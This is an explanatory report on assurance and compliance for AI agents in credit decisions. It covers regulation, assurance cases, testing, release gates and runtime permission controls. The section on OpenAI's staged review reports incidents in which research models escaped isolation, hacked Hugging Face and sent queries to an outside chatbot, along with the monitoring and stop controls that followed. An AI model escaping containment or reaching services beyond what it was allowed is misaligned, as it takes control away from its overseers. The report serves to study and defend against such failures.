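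The draft defines an event to include an expected change that does not happen. Suppose the policy requires every application with mismatched names to go to a reviewer, and one application never gets there. The missing review is an event, but a log that records only what the programs did would not contain it.

The logging draft also relies on other documents, including a draft on risk management and the international standard ISO/IEC 24970. The ISO/IEC standard, now at the final-draft stage, describes common logging capabilities and an information model for use with a risk management system. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary from the German electrical engineering association, describes an earlier draft in which routine operation, automated monitoring and human oversight could each trigger logging. That draft offered a sample data structure but did not require it, so two compliant systems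 could still produce logs that an auditor cannot easily compare.

### The United States and Canada

SR 26-2, the US bank regulators' non-binding guidance on model risk, replaced the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026), a notice from the federal deposit insurer, confirms that non-compliance with the guidance "alone" will not lead to supervisory criticism. But a footnote in the Federal Reserve's version says regulators may still act against violations of law, and against unsafe or unsound practices, that stem from poor management of model risk. An examiner can therefore act if a bank's careless use of a model leads to unlawful refusals.

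SR 26-2 would also cover only part of the identity-checking system. A conventional statistical credit score counts as a model under the guidance, but fixed rules with no statistical or economic theory behind them do not. Generative and agentic AI fall outside it because the regulators consider them "novel and rapidly evolving", so each bank has to choose suitable controls for them under its general risk management. The agents that recommend a rejection therefore get the least specific guidance of any part of the system.

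Credit law has no such gap. In 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a circular telling lenders that use complex models not to pick reasons from a sample checklist unless those were the real reasons. The Bureau withdrew the circular in May 2025, but the duty to give the real reasons is in Regulation B itself, and Guda and colleagues report that the 2026 amendments to the regulation left that duty unchanged.

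FINRA's 2026 oversight report was the first of its annual reports to treat AI agents as a distinct supervisory category, according to Guda and colleagues. FINRA wants firms to consider guardrails that restrict what agents do, and it holds firms responsible for decisions that generative AI influences, however autonomous the agent. FINRA does not oversee consumer lenders that are not broker-dealers, but they could still use the report as a guide to what a US supervisor looks for.

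Canada's federal Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions has taken a different course from the US bank regulators. Its model risk guideline, E-23, includes AI and machine learning and takes effect on 1 May 2027. In July, *Your AI made a decision, and Canadian regulators want to know how* (Friesen, 2026) reported that banks and insurers had less than a year to prove to regulators how their AI makes decisions. A bank that runs the same agents in both countries can't rely on the US exclusion in Canada.

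### Build now or wait

A lender might reasonably wait, since so much is unfinished. EU legislators concede in the amending regulation that late standards made compliance more burdensome than expected, and that keeping the August 2026 date risked a significant rise in costs. A lender that builds early could also prepare for the wrong requirements. The Act originally required the Commission to issue a binding template for the post-market monitoring plan, but the amendment replaced it with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. A lender that had prepared for a binding format would have wasted some of its work.

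Makers of medical devices and some other Annex I products have a better reason to wait. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing product law already gives equal or greater protection. In those areas it can limit the duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, which include most of those in the table. A device maker that prepares for every duty now may repeat work it has already done under medical-device law. Lenders can't expect the same relief, because the provision does not cover Annex III.

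Lawyers have mostly advised against waiting. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) calls it a mistake to view the amendment as a broad pause, and White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* advises businesses to update their compliance plans. Law firms sell such advice, so their warnings carry limited weight without figures for the cost of starting late.

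The duties already in force are a stronger reason to start. Regulation B binds US lenders. In the EU, the Austrian telephone customer won the right to an explanation under data protection law rather than the AI Act. Guda and colleagues also cite the SCHUFA judgment, in which the Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

The same components also serve several regulatory regimes. In the identity-checking system, the layer that checks and records tool calls supports human oversight under the AI Act, the guardrails that FINRA describes, and the records that US credit law requires. A lender that builds this layer for one regulator has already done much of the work that the others require.

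The regimes overlap only in part. SR 26-2 and Guideline E-23 differ on whether they cover agents, and a log that satisfies the draft EU standard may not be enough to explain a single refusal. Guda and colleagues compare the regimes from their experience of one US deployment and do not estimate what it would have cost to wait.

A lender doesn't have to make one choice for the whole system. For each row of the table, it can ask whether a duty already in force needs the evidence, and how hard the component would be to change later. On that basis it should build these now:

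- the case identifier;
- the record of model and policy versions;
- the factors behind each refusal;
- the permission check on tools and the means to halt a case.

A lender can wait until the standards settle to choose event names, file formats and the layout of the monitoring plan. The retention period should be a setting that staff can change, and it should not default to keeping everything forever, because data protection law limits how long a lender may hold personal data. A lender that wants official help with quality management sooner can use the *Quality management system guideline* from AESIA, the Spanish AI supervisor. The guideline includes a self-assessment questionnaire and a section on financial institutions.

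Records are the most urgent item because nobody can create them afterwards. A lender can write a risk management policy in November 2027, but it can't then record which policy its agents applied in March.

A lender also has little time to wait for the logging standard. EN 18286 took about three months to go from adoption to the Official Journal. If the logging standard is published on 30 May 2027 and takes as long to reach the Official Journal, a lender that waited for it would have about three months left before the duty begins on 2 December. The draft went out for comment more than 15 months after the due date in CEN's listing. Another delay of that length would push publication to September 2028, nine months after the duty begins.

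## Assembling the evidence before release

After a lender has worked out its claims and built the components that support them, it still has to decide whether the finished system is ready for applicants. An assurance case organizes the lender's test results, design documents and drill reports into one argument, so that a reviewer can check each step and see what is missing.

### How an assurance case works

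An assurance case applies only to a stated use, and Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, likewise tie a safety case to the setting in which the system will run. A team usually builds a case from the top down:

1. It writes a *top claim* about the system as a whole.
2. It sets out the *context*, which includes the users, the conditions of use and the exact version of the system.
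3. It divides the top claim into sub-claims and explains why they are enough, taken together, to establish it.
4. It attaches evidence to each sub-claim that it does not divide further.
5. It looks for doubts that could defeat any of these steps, and records how it dealt with them.

Teams often draw the result as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a diagram format with different shapes for claims, reasoning, context and evidence.

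It is easy to forget to explain why the sub-claims are enough to support the main claim. Suppose the lender shows that each of its four sub-agents works. The system could still reject the wrong person if the orchestrating agent combines their results badly, so the lender needs a further sub-claim about that agent.

A doubt that could defeat a step is a *defeater*. In 2015 John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute set out a method built on defeaters, called *eliminative argumentation*. It distinguishes doubts by what they attack. Suppose the claim is that the system rejects fewer than 1 in 100 genuine passport holders, and the evidence is a replay of old cases:

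- The claim itself may be false. A government might issue a new passport design that the system always rejects, and these passports might make up 3 percent of applications.
- The evidence may be wrong. The "known answers" in the old cases came from human reviewers, who may have rejected some genuine applicants too.
- The evidence may be right but irrelevant. The replay covered last year's applicants, and the lender has since started advertising to recent immigrants.

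Under this method, a team gains confidence by removing reasons for doubt. Replaying another thousand of last year's cases would not remove any of those doubts.

### A small case for the identity check

The following case for the identity-checking system uses invented figures. Its top claim is "In its first year, release 1 of the identity check will be acceptable for recommending decisions on US applicants who present a passport, a driving licence or a residence permit." The lender defines "acceptable" as meeting four sub-claims.

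| Sub-claim | Evidence | Main doubt | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The check rejects fewer than 1 in 100 genuine applicants, for every document type | Replays of 1,200 passports (4 wrongly rejected), 600 driving licences (1) and 40 residence permits (none) | The old answers may be wrong; a second reviewer rechecked a sample | Fails for residence permits |
| Nobody gets approval without a valid document number | Ordinary code checks the number; testers tried 300 times to get round it | An agent might reach the approval service by another route; engineers removed that permission | Holds |
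| Two runs of one application disagree in fewer than 2 cases out of 100 | 1,000 old applications, each run twice, with 11 disagreements | The vendor may change the model | Holds for the tested version |
| A reviewer can stop any letter before it goes out | 20 timed drills | All the drills took place in office hours | Holds if letters go out only in office hours |

For passports and driving licences, the 95 percent upper bound on the rate of wrongful rejection is about 0.8 percent, which is within the limit. The system made no mistakes in 40 trials with residence permits, but by the arithmetic behind the 3/n rule, this only shows that the rate is below about 7 percent. The sub-claim fails for lack of evidence, so the top claim that depends on it also fails.

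The overall rate of wrongful rejections, five in 1,840 replays (0.27 percent), would not have shown this because most of the replays were of passports.

The lender could collect at least 260 more genuine permits and test the system on them. It could also accept a limit of 7 percent for permits, but it would then have to justify exposing immigrants to a higher risk of wrongful refusal than other applicants. The quickest solution is to narrow the top claim to one the lender can defend, by excluding permits, and send applicants who use permits to human reviewers until there is enough evidence.

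### AMLAS and its successors

A team that writes its first assurance case from a blank page will probably leave something out. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, offer a process and a set of reusable argument patterns for a machine-learning component. The team produces the evidence while it develops the component. AMLAS has six stages, each with its own part of the argument:

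1. *Scoping*: what does the wider system need from this component to be safe?
2. *Requirements*: what performance and robustness does that need imply for the model?
3. *Data*: are the data relevant, complete, accurate and balanced enough?
4. *Learning*: did the developers train and choose the model in a way that suits the requirements?
5. *Verification*: does the model meet the requirements on data that the developers did not use?
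6. *Deployment*: does the component still meet them inside the real system?

AMLAS involves a lot of work, even for one component in a deliberately simple setting. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies it to the pedestrian detector of an emergency braking system that runs in a driving simulator, and counts 34 pieces of safety evidence that the process requires.

A lender that trains its own model to spot forged documents could follow all six stages, but one that uses a vendor's language model can't complete the data and learning stages, because it neither chose the training data nor trained the model. It has to get that evidence from the vendor or rely more on the verification and deployment stages.

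Researchers are adapting AMLAS to models that don't learn from a fixed dataset. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) presents AMLAS-RL, for components that learn by trial and reward. The data and learning stages overlap for these components, because the reward that developers set in the learning stage influences which situations the component explores, and so what data it gets. The paper illustrates the method with a delivery vehicle finding its way to a goal. The researchers plan to try it on a physical robot, so AMLAS-RL is still some way from proven use. Ibrahim Habli, who helped develop AMLAS, also co-wrote the paper by Feakins and colleagues, which rethinks the foundations of safety cases for the most advanced AI models.

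### Setting the pass mark before the test

The sub-claims in the lender's case are convincing only if the lender set their limits before it saw the test results. Otherwise, it could have set each limit just above the measured rate. The Epic sepsis model's score depended heavily on which predictions researchers counted, so anyone who chose the measure after seeing the results could have picked the one that made the model look better.

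Repeated attempts cause the same problem even with a fixed limit. Suppose an unacceptable system has a 5 percent chance of passing a test. If the team tries ten versions of the prompt, each on fresh cases, and all ten are unacceptable, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. If the team reports only the version that passed, a reviewer will think the evidence is far stronger than it is.

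Before testing, the lender should write down the measure, the group of applicants, the limit, the number of trials and any permitted exclusions. It should record every attempt and keep back a final set of cases that the developers don't see during development. If the first version fails on those cases and the developers study the failures, the next version needs a new set of cases.

A team may not know enough at the start to choose sensible limits. It might set a strict limit on a harmless error and overlook a serious one. A pilot lets the team explore freely, choose limits from what it learns, and then test them on new cases. If a limit later changes, the record should show the old limit, the reason for the change and who approved it.

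### Testing for consistency

Consistency needs several tests, because a system can be steady in one respect and erratic in another.

**Repeated runs.** Getting the same answer from five runs of an application is weak evidence that the system is consistent. If the system gives a different answer in one run out of ten, all five runs will still agree 59 percent of the time. A tester needs 29 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing the other answer at least once.

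To measure the whole system, the lender can run many applications twice each. Suppose there are only two outcomes, approval or no approval, and an application gets approval in a share p of runs. Two runs then disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). The consistency score of Rabanser and colleagues, (2p − 1)², equals 1 − 4p(1 − p), so the average score over all applications is

consistency = 1 − 2D

where D is the share of pairs that disagree. With 11 disagreements in 1,000 pairs, the identity check scores 0.978. Paired runs are a cheap way to measure the overall rate, but they don't reveal which applicants the system is unsure about. If one of them complains, the lender needs to rerun that case many times.

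**Reworded inputs.** The next test changes the form of an application but not its meaning. Testers might write "12 Elm St, #4" instead of "Apartment 4, 12 Elm Street", or supply the documents in a different order. They should compare the results with reruns of the unchanged application. If the result changes in 1 percent of reruns but 5 percent of reworded versions, the rewording probably accounts for most of the changes in the second group. A person should check the reworded versions, since a language model used to write them may drop a detail that matters.

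To check that the system treats like cases alike, testers change a fact that should make no difference, such as a loan applicant's surname, and see whether the answer changes. This is harder for a characteristic such as gender, which can also affect income, debts and employment history. If testers change only the gender field, they will miss discrimination that works through these other fields, but if they change the other fields too, they will also count as discrimination differences that the lender is allowed to consider.

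Kareem and Çeliktaş (2026), in *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems*, propose that before deployment a lender commit to a causal graph, a diagram of which facts influence which others. The lender labels each path from a protected characteristic to the decision as allowed or forbidden. Kareem and Çeliktaş then calculate the *Causal Harm Rate*, the share of applicants whose decision would change if a change in their gender took effect only through the forbidden paths.

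The test used 10,000 synthetic credit applicants modelled on statistics from the Palestine Monetary Authority. With direct discrimination built in, the decision changed for 43 percent of applicants, and men's and women's approval rates differed by 29 percentage points. When gender affected the decision only through allowed factors, the harm rate was zero, although women's approval rate was still almost 7 points lower than men's.

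The measure depends on the graph. When Kareem and Çeliktaş left the direct path from gender to the decision out of the graph, the measured harm rate fell from 43 to 1.2 percent, although the discrimination was still there. A lender could therefore hide discrimination by leaving out a path or labelling a forbidden one as allowed. Publishing the graph in advance does not prevent this, but it lets outsiders challenge the graph. The researchers also knew the true graph because they had created the applicants, whereas a real lender has to rely on experts' judgement.

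### Different answers at temperature zero

Engineers often set a language model's *temperature* to zero to make it repeatable, but the same input often still gives different outputs. A model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and scores every possible next token. The temperature controls how much chance affects the choice. At zero the model always takes the highest-scoring token, so in theory the same input should always give the same output.

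For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, gave a large open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, with answers of 1,000 tokens each. They got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

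The cause is that computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and the second 4 disappears in the same way. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and adding 1,000 gives 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

A server handles requests from many users in batches, and the batch size depends on how busy the server is. The programs that run on the graphics chip may add numbers in a different order for a different batch size, which slightly changes the tokens' scores. This usually has no effect on the answer, but when two tokens have nearly equal scores, it can change which one is chosen, and every later token is then generated from different text. One user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using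 the server.

He and colleagues rewrote normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention (the step in which the model relates each token to earlier ones) so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical. They measured the slowdown on a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, with 1,000 requests of about 100 tokens on one chip. The standard software took 26 seconds, their first version took 55, and a version with faster attention took 42, about 60 percent longer than the standard.

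The delay would hardly matter to a lender with 100 cases a day. But the model runs on a vendor's servers, and only the vendor can change how those servers do arithmetic. The lender can ask the vendor for a repeatable mode, or run an open-weight model on its own machines.

Repeatable output does not show that an answer is right, or that two similar applicants get the same treatment. It also hides close decisions. An ordinary server sometimes gives two different answers for the same applicant, which is a sign that the applicant was on the borderline. A repeatable server gives the same answer every time, even when a change as small as a missing comma might reverse it. A lender that makes its model repeatable therefore needs to rely more on reworded inputs and less on repeated runs.

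Repeating a run exactly also requires identical inputs, so the lender has to save what each tool returned and supply it again. If the credit bureau has updated its file since the first run, a different answer does not mean that the model is inconsistent.

### Generating evidence automatically

Teams often write compliance documents separately from the code, and the documents fall out of date. Two designs from 2026 produce evidence as part of the work.

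*Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues, 2026) uses OSCAL, the Open Security Controls Assessment Language. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology developed this format so that programs could read security requirements and test results, and the US government's cloud security programme requires it. The paper adds 16 fields for AI, including the measure, the limit, the reason for that limit and the risk that the check addresses. Another field sets whether a failed check produces a record, a warning or a halt.

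A compliance officer writes the checks in a file, and a developer adds a few lines around the training code. The software runs the checks, records which data, model and program versions it used, and writes the results in OSCAL. When a check fails, the software adds an item to a list of things to fix.

Cilla Ugarte and colleagues tried it on two systems. The first was a simple statistical credit model trained on 1,000 German loan records. It passed four of five checks but scored 0.286 on age bias, below the required minimum of 0.50. The developers then adjusted the training data to reduce gender bias, and the resulting model had 79.5 percent accuracy and a very small gap between men and women. The age bias remained because the adjustment didn't address it. The second system was a ready-made model that labels 105 anatomical structures in CT scans, for which the software produced 37 results.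 Neither test involved a language model. The lead author founded the company that makes the software.

The credit example also contains a mistake that no file format would catch. The gender ratio is 0.818 in the results, which passes the minimum of 0.80, but 0.787 in the discussion, which fails. The second figure comes from rates of 35.16 percent for women and 27.68 percent for men. In the public dataset, these are the shares of women and men labelled as *bad* credit risks, so the check seems to have compared the wrong outcome. Comparing the shares of good risks would give about 0.90. Even when the software records its calculations precisely, a person still has to check that they measure the right outcome.

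Moghaddam (2026), in *Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs*, applies the idea to arguments. A language model drafts an argument as a graph of claims, rules, evidence and assumptions. An ordinary program then checks the graph before it can enter the official record:

- Every claim must cite stored evidence, or carry a label as an assumption that a person has to approve.
- The evidence must come from an approved source.
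- All the steps that the policy requires must be present.
- Conflicts between claims must appear openly in the graph.
- The record must show which model, prompt and documents produced each part, and who edited it.

If the graph breaks a rule, the program sends it back with an explanation, and the model or a person repairs it.

This prevents a language model from including a claim without a source, but the program checks only that a citation exists, not that the evidence supports the claim. For example, "The applicant's address is correct" could pass with a link to a passport scan that contains no address. Moghaddam illustrates the design with worked examples but has not tested it in use, so nobody knows how often such mismatches would occur or how much time the drafting would save.

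Both designs are typical of the field. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of engineering methods for responsible AI and found that many propose architectures or prototypes, while fewer test them under realistic production conditions. A lender could sensibly use such tools to collect test results and version numbers, which people do slowly and with mistakes, but it has less reason to trust the tools to judge whether an argument is sound.

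### The release gate

A *release gate* is the point at which someone uses the assurance case to decide whether a system may go into use. The decision should cover one exact combination of component versions. If a lender has two versions of the model, three of the prompt and four of the policy, it has 24 possible systems, and tests of one do not establish how the other 23 behave.

For the identity check, the approval would list:

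- the model's exact version and settings, including the temperature;
- the prompts of the orchestrating agent and the four sub-agents;
- the version of the verification policy;
- the tools, with each agent's permissions;
- the test cases and any reference data that the agents look up.

The lender can enforce the approval with a *cryptographic hash*, a short code that is calculated from a file and changes if anyone alters the file. The release program calculates a hash for the list of parts and starts the system only if that hash is on record as approved. This works only if the list identifies the parts exactly. If the vendor updates the model but keeps its name, the hash stays the same, so the contract should require a fixed version.

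*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes a gate of this type that regulators and insurers could also use. An assessor would score a deployment from 0 to 100 on each of risk, alignment with human goals, effects on third parties, human control and auditability. The deployment must reach the minimum on every score, and in safety-critical uses the lower end of each score's uncertainty range must reach it too. If required evidence is missing, the gate refuses approval or passes the case to a person before any scoring begins. The result is approval, conditional approval or refusal, and approvals expire.

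The rules for missing evidence and for one exact deployment are useful to any lender, whatever it thinks of the scores. The scores are harder to defend. A score of 70 for "alignment" looks precise but combines many judgements, and a claim such as "fewer than 1 in 100 genuine applicants" is easier to test. A higher score must also mean a better result on every measure, so a high score for risk has to mean low risk. Saparning proposes an institution that does not exist and has no results from using it.

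Who decides on the release matters as much as the evidence. The developers know the system best, but they have a deadline and have spent months trying to make it work. It is better for them to present the case to a named person outside the team who can refuse the release. For the identity check, this might be the head of compliance, with a reviewer from the team that handles referred cases. The record should include the decision-maker's reasons, any conditions and the doubts they accepted. For the lender, the conditions would be that residence permits go to human reviewers and that letters go out only in office hours.

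### Staged review at OpenAI

OpenAI reviews a model's safety more than once, because the dangers change as more people get access to it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal use and public release. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document.

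| Stage | Who uses the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in an isolated environment | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal use | Staff, in their real work | The model's alignment, classifiers that block dangerous requests, and monitoring |
| Public release | Individuals and organisations | Alignment, classifiers and investigation of misuse afterwards |

OpenAI's argument changes from stage to stage. During research, the argument depends on keeping the model contained, because OpenAI does not yet rely on alignment, the model's tendency to behave as its developers intend. Once staff use the model, it can reach the internet and the company's messages and source code. The argument then depends more on how the model behaves, and OpenAI tests whether the model evades security restrictions and how easily people can monitor it.

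Two incidents in 2026 show how such an argument can fail. In both, the claim "research models cannot reach the internet" was false. In July, OpenAI's models got past internal isolation during a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, a research agent found a flaw in the system that translates internet addresses and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected the September problem within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the job.

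日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent barriers. A central system can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The 35 seconds don't include the time staff take to decide, which may explain much of the delay in September. However, OpenAI's monitoring now stops a job automatically if it detects internet access.

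OpenAI is less advanced with full safety cases. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability can bring unexpected behaviour. The early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of model misbehaviour. OpenAI was still writing the framework that would formalise these practices.

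Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees their decisions. The leaders who approve a release therefore also have a commercial interest in it. A lender has the same problem on a smaller scale if the executive who ordered the system also approves it.

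### Do assurance cases only look for confirmation?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to notice the evidence that it is. A tidy argument can also make a weak claim look strong, and critics often cite the safety case for Britain's Nimrod aircraft as an example. The criticism applies to the lender's case too, because a team that wants to release the identity check could easily report the average over 1,840 replays and never ask about residence permits.

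Leveson proposes that engineers try instead to show that the system is unsafe. Eliminative argumentation builds this into the case by requiring the team to list its doubts. The team can then express its confidence as the number of doubts removed, such as five out of eight. This count can mislead if the five were trivial and one of the remaining three is that the system rejects a whole class of applicants. The team may also list only the doubts it already knows how to answer.

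The lender could instead give the job to people who gain nothing from the release. A small group of reviewers could spend a week looking for document types, surnames or sequences of actions that disprove a claim. Every doubt they raise would stay in the case, including those the team couldn't resolve. Outsiders can go further. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the access the company began giving four research organisations for this purpose in November 2026.

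Reviewers also need time to read the case. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) notes that assurance cases can run to several hundred pages and that people still review them mostly by hand. The paper turns review criteria into formal rules and has language models apply them, with a person still involved. *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation* (2026), which is about drafting such cases with AI, cites earlier work in which researchers used AI to suggest defeaters.

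A language model can suggest dozens of doubts in a few minutes, and even one good suggestion may justify reading the rest. Treating a lack of further suggestions as evidence that no doubts remain is riskier. Language models share many of each other's errors, so a model reviewing a case may miss the same gap as the model that drafted it. The lender can test a reviewer, human or machine, by removing a piece of evidence from a copy of the case or adding a false claim to it, then checking whether the reviewer finds the problem.

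## Placing controls between the model and its effects

Most claims in the lender's assurance case rest on tests, which show how the system behaved in past cases. But in every new case, ordinary code enforces the claim that nobody gets approved without a valid document number. A control like this lets a lender make a promise about the system even though the lender can't fully predict what the model will do.

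### Separating the proposal from the decision

The model proposes an action, a separate component decides whether to allow it, and the action can't take effect any other way. Security engineers call the deciding component a *reference monitor*. According to *Agenra* (2026), which presents a language for writing the monitor's rules, the agent may request actions but must not be able to change the rules or approve its own requests, and the monitor and its path to the tools must be safe from tampering. The monitor can also enforce only the rules that have been written down.

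A lender can prevent an agent from bypassing the tool layer by giving only that layer the access keys for outside services. An agent that contacted the credit bureau directly would get no data.

Putting rules in the model's instructions is a weaker safeguard than placing controls between the model and its effects. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) studied an airline customer service agent in a benchmark. The agent had the airline's policy in its instructions, but the booking tools carried out any well-formed request, including forbidden ones. In 78 percent of the failures, the database ended up wrong even though no tool had reported an error.

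The researchers then added four short programs that checked each proposed change against the database and blocked it if it broke a rule. With GPT-4o mini, a small, older model, the share of successful runs rose from 29.6 to 42.0 percent, and a repeat with three times as many runs showed almost the same gain. With the stronger GPT-5.2, the share rose from 61.2 to 71.6 percent in a single experiment.

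Nearly all the gain with the smaller model came from the program that checked whether a booking was eligible for cancellation. It blocked 161 requests, all correctly. In one task, a customer lies to obtain a cancellation that the policy forbids. The agent passed 16 of 16 runs with the checks and at most 1 of 16 without them, because the program's decision was based on the booking, not on what the customer said.

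The evidence comes from one benchmark, and the researchers wrote and tested the checks on the same tasks. In a retail benchmark whose tools already enforced their own rules, extra checks didn't improve results. Even with the checks, most runs with the smaller model failed, because blocking a forbidden change doesn't help an agent find the permitted one.

### One tool call, step by step

Suppose the identity check's credit-bureau agent needs an applicant's file. In the design of Guda and colleagues, the tool layer handles the call as follows:

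1. It wraps the request in an envelope with the case identifier, a hash of the data and a reference to the policy.
2. It checks permission: may this agent use this tool, in this way, for this case?
3. It checks the data boundary: may data of this kind go to this destination?
4. It checks that the policy behind the request is valid and current.
5. It records that the call is about to start.
6. It calls the credit bureau.
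7. It records that the call has finished, with hashes of the request and the response.

The record in step 5 matters if the software crashes. If the software recorded only finished calls, a crash just after step 6 would leave the bureau with an enquiry that the lender could not account for. With both records, a reviewer can see that a call started but never finished.

If a check fails, the tool layer records the failure and the case goes to a person. A control *fails closed* if it treats a check that can't be completed, for example because the policy store is offline, as a failed check. Tallam makes this the default too. The airline checks of Reddy and colleagues *fail open*, meaning that a request goes ahead if a check crashes, so that a bug in the check doesn't block legitimate requests. That is reasonable in an experiment, but a lender that did the same could not claim that its rule holds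 in every case.

Stopping an action is different from refusing an applicant. A system that sends rejection letters while its policy store is offline has failed harmfully. The right response to a failed check also depends on the action. Suppressing a sepsis alert because a check crashed could harm the patient, so the system should show the alert to a nurse and mark it as unchecked.

### Five rules and a final check

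The five rules that Guda and colleagues apply to every case can be written as formulas, where E(c) is the list of events recorded for case c and e is one event in that list.

| Rule | Applies to | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| One case identifier throughout | every event | case(e) = c |
| Least privilege: an agent has only the permissions its task needs | every tool call | capability(e) ∈ Allowed(role(e), workflow(e)) |
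| Current approved policy | every policy lookup | approved(policy(e)) and in_force(policy(e), time(e)) |
| Redaction before the model sees data | every model call | data(e) ∈ Redacted and personal_data(e) = ∅ |
| Reconstructable basis | the whole case | Reconstruct(E(c)) = (tools, policy, redaction, factors) |

Before the system saves a decision, a final check fetches every event with the case identifier. It looks for gaps in the event numbering, a missing policy, a model call without a redaction record, or a decision without supporting tool calls. It then checks whether any rule was violated. The result is "complete", "incomplete" if evidence is missing, or "failed" if the chain of events is broken or a rule was violated. Only a complete case gets an automatic decision, and the rest go to a person.

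Guda and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, this check returns "complete" exactly when all five rules hold. They show that none of the tests finds a fault if all the rules hold, and that at least one does if any rule is broken.

The proof is short because the tests closely mirror the rules, so much depends on the assumptions:

- Every tool call and every model call passes through its control point.
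- The events record every field that the rules test.
- The components that the check relies on are correct, including the list of permissions, the policy labels and the detector of personal data.
- The extraction and redaction programs run inside the area where the data may legally be.
- Nobody can delete or rewrite events unnoticed.

According to Guda and colleagues, the first assumption is the most likely to fail in practice. The system numbers each event when it writes the record, so an event that disappears later leaves a gap in the numbering, but a call that never reached the record does not. The final check could therefore return "complete" for a case in which an agent had broken a rule.

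A lender can look for calls that bypassed the tool layer by comparing its own records with an outside party's. If the credit bureau bills the lender for 2,050 lookups in a month and the tool layer recorded 2,000, 50 lookups may have bypassed that layer.

The third assumption failed when the agents applied a superseded policy. The policy store still listed the old version as approved, so a check that relied on the store's labels would have passed those cases.

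The rules also only partly protect the model from being steered by text in an application. Extraction and redaction remove most of the text, but a misleading value in a permitted field can still reach the model. An audit can detect this if the recorded factors differ from those the policy would produce, but not if the result still looks consistent with the policy.

Guda and colleagues have published an open-source version of the rules and the final check. Its tests confirm that the check agrees with the five rules on randomly generated synthetic cases. This supports the logic of the theorem, but it can't show that the assumptions hold in the lender's system, which is separate from the published code.

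### The five-plane architecture

The identity-checking system checks permission for each call separately. Tallam proposes a design in which the decision can also depend on who delegated the task and what the agent did earlier.

The design has five parts, which Tallam calls planes. The reasoning plane makes each decision. The network, identity, endpoint and data planes carry it out with familiar tools such as firewalls, short-lived credentials, checks on the machine running the agent, and limits on which records the agent can retrieve. Tallam uses a single decision-maker because four separate systems might each permit an action that is forbidden in the context of the whole task.

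Permissions can only shrink as one agent delegates to another. If K₀ is the set of permissions held by the person who starts a task, and K₁ to Kₙ are the sets held by each agent in the chain, the last agent can use only the permissions that appear in all of them:

K* = K₀ ∩ K₁ ∩ … ∩ Kₙ

Suppose a staff member is allowed to read applications, order credit reports and approve letters. They give the orchestrating agent the first two permissions, and the orchestrating agent gives the credit-bureau agent permission only to order reports. Even if the credit-bureau agent's account were mistakenly set up to allow approving letters, the agent could not approve them for this task, because the orchestrating agent never had that permission. Each permission has an expiry time, which an agent can shorten but not extend when it delegates.

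The reasoning plane keeps a record of earlier steps in a session. A lender could use this to stop an agent from opening two applicants' records in the same session, even though opening either one alone would be fine. Tallam also ties human approval to the effect of an action, so if paying out money requires approval, the requirement applies whichever tool the agent uses.

Most permission systems can only allow or deny a request. Tallam adds six other responses, shown here with examples from the identity check.

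| Response | What the system does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Suspends the agent until a question is settled | Wait while the system rechecks a permission |
| Escalate | Asks a person or another authority to decide | Send a proposed rejection to a reviewer |
| Narrow | Continues with fewer permissions | Let the agent read one application instead of all of them |
| Modify | Changes the action before it happens | Replace a passport number with a token |
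| Defer | Waits for a condition, up to a deadline | Wait for a security check on the agent's machine |
| Roll back | Returns to an earlier point and reverses completed effects | Restore an applicant's previous status |

Rolling back has an obvious limit, because the lender can't unsend a letter. Tallam therefore requires explicit authorisation for actions that nobody can reverse.

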